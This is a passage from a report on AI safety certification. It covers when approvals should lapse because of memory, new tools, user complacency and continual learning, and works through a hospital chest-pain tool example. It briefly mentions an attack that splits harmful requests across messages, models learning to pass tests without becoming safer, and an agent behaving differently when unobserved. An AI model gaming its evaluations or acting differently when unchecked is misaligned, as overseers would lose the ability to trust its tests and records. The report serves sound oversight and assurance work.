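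That is true of the weights, but the system around them can change as well. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how an agent with persistent memory may store misleading content in one conversation and treat it as established knowledge in another. Even with the same weights, the agent people use in June may behave differently from the one testers approved in January. An approval should therefore name the memory as part of the system, and lapse if somebody turns it on or connects it to a new source.

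New tools can invalidate a certificate because they change the consequences of a mistake. If a chatbot misreads a request to archive some files, its user gets a wrong answer, but once it has permission to manage files, the same mistake could delete them. Kasneci and Kasneci also warn that a model that follows the rules under one set of tools, incentives and monitoring conditions may not do so under another.

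New users matter if they use the system differently. A chatbot tested on single questions might refuse every harmful one, but a determined user can spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore recommend assessing whole interactions, which a certificate based on single questions doesn't cover.

The same users can also become less careful over time. Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong in 2% of cases and clinicians catch 80% of its errors, so 0.4% of patients receive a wrong diagnosis. After years of good experience with the model, the clinicians check less carefully and catch only 40%. The rate of wrong diagnoses triples to 1.2%, although the model is as accurate as before. A monitor that tracks only the model's accuracy would miss this, and a certificate that lapses only with a new version would stay valid. The hospital would need to measure how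 often clinicians catch errors, for example with test cases that contain known mistakes.

Learning during deployment is the hardest case, because no single update triggers a new assessment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Users who push back against a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the report on its refusals no longer describes the current model. The Initiative said in January 2026 that continual learning was not yet in use at scale in frontier models.

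Testing such a system continuously could create another problem, because it may learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. The Initiative suggests setting limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, re-evaluating it automatically when it exceeds them, and stating how long each evaluation remains valid.

The usefulness of a drift limit depends on how drift is measured. Suppose the limit allows a model's answers to change on at most 1% of ordinary prompts. If requests for help with cyberattacks make up 0.1% of those prompts, the model could go from refusing all of them to answering all of them and stay well within the limit. Monitoring the internal mechanisms that produce refusals might reveal this sooner, but the Initiative acknowledges that mature tools for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns don't exist yet.

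Srivastava and Sah model ageing evidence with a simple curve,

$$\operatorname{Conf}(t) \approx \operatorname{Conf}_0\, e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the evidence loses its relevance. If confidence starts at 95%, the threshold is 90% and $\lambda$ is 0.1% a week, the certificate lasts about a year. At 1% a week it lasts just over five weeks. They stress that the curve is only an illustration and that real changes are often sudden. An expiry date is a useful backstop for changes nobody has noticed, but if a new model arrives on Tuesday, the old certificate shouldn't last until the end of the month.

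European law already uses one trigger of this kind. High-risk systems that are on the market before the new requirements apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. It's harder to tell when that has happened if a system changes a little every day.

### A worked assessment

The hospital, tool and figures in this example are invented for this report. An emergency department uses an AI tool that reads the heart tracing and first blood test of patients with chest pain. The tool clears those it classifies as unlikely to be having a heart attack, and doctors send them home. The hospital's safety constraint is that fewer than 0.5% of cleared patients are having a heart attack.

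In 2025 the tool cleared 10,000 patients, and eight of them returned to the hospital within 30 days with a heart attack that it had missed. That is 0.08%, which looks comfortably safe. But patients may also go to another hospital, recover without a diagnosis or die at home, and then the record is the same as for a healthy patient. The eight returns fit two very different situations:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
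|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks missed among 10,000 cleared patients | 16 (0.16%) | 80 (0.8%) |
| Share of those patients who return to this hospital | 50% | 10% |
| Expected returns | 8 | 8 |

These two situations are the ambiguous pair. A cleared patient has the same 0.08% chance of returning with a missed heart attack in both, so counting returns for another ten years wouldn't tell them apart.

A second blood test a few hours later can detect heart attacks that the tool missed. In the first half of 2026, the hospital gives this test to 2,000 randomly chosen cleared patients before they go home. It assumes that the test detects at least 90% of heart attacks. The hospital decides in advance to certify the tool only if three or fewer patients test positive, because the 95% upper bound on the share of cleared patients with a missed heart attack then stays below 0.5%. If the true share is 0.8%,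 the chance of three or fewer positives is about 0.03%. If it is 0.16%, the chance is about 67%, so the hospital would fail to certify a safe tool about a third of the time. Testing more patients would make that less likely.

The second test finds two heart attacks. The measured rate is 0.1%, and the upper bound, after allowing for heart attacks that the test may miss, is 0.35%. The hospital can write:

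> Between January and June 2026, fewer than 0.35% of the adults whom version 3 of the tool cleared at this hospital were having a heart attack (95% confidence). This is within our limit of 0.5%. The claim rests on a second blood test for 2,000 randomly chosen patients and assumes that the test detects at least 90% of heart attacks. The claim is about the average and doesn't show that any particular patient is safe.

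The statement covers a period that is over. To keep using the tool, the hospital has to assume that the rate won't rise, and it can partly check this by giving the second test to 200 randomly chosen cleared patients a month. It withdraws approval if five of these tests are positive within six months. If the tool had started to miss 0.8%, the hospital would have about a 93% chance of withdrawing approval. At 0.16%, the chance of withdrawing it unnecessarily would be about 3%.

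The approval ends at once if the hospital gets a new version of the tool or a new machine for the first blood test, or decides to use the tool for a group of patients the sample didn't include. The hospital also has to review the claim if new research shows that the second test detects fewer heart attacks than the hospital assumed.

Now suppose that the hospital can't carry out the second test and has no access to other hospitals' records. Nothing separates the pair, so the wording has to change:

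> In 2025, eight of the 10,000 patients whom the tool cleared returned to this hospital within 30 days with a missed heart attack. We don't know how many others had one. If at least 30% of patients with a missed heart attack return here, the tool meets our limit of 0.5% (95% confidence). We have no evidence that this many return, so we don't certify the tool for sending patients home.

The hospital can still use the tool safely in both situations. It could let the tool add tests for patients whom doctors would have sent home, but never cancel a test that a doctor would have ordered.

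For an AI agent's hidden dispositions, operators will often have to use the weaker wording, because they have no second test with a known detection rate. A company whose agent pays invoices might write:

> In its first year, the agent asked for approval for all 4,000 payments above £10,000. Neither this record nor our tests show what it would do if it believed that nobody was checking. Our bank therefore rejects any payment above £10,000 that lacks a manager's code.
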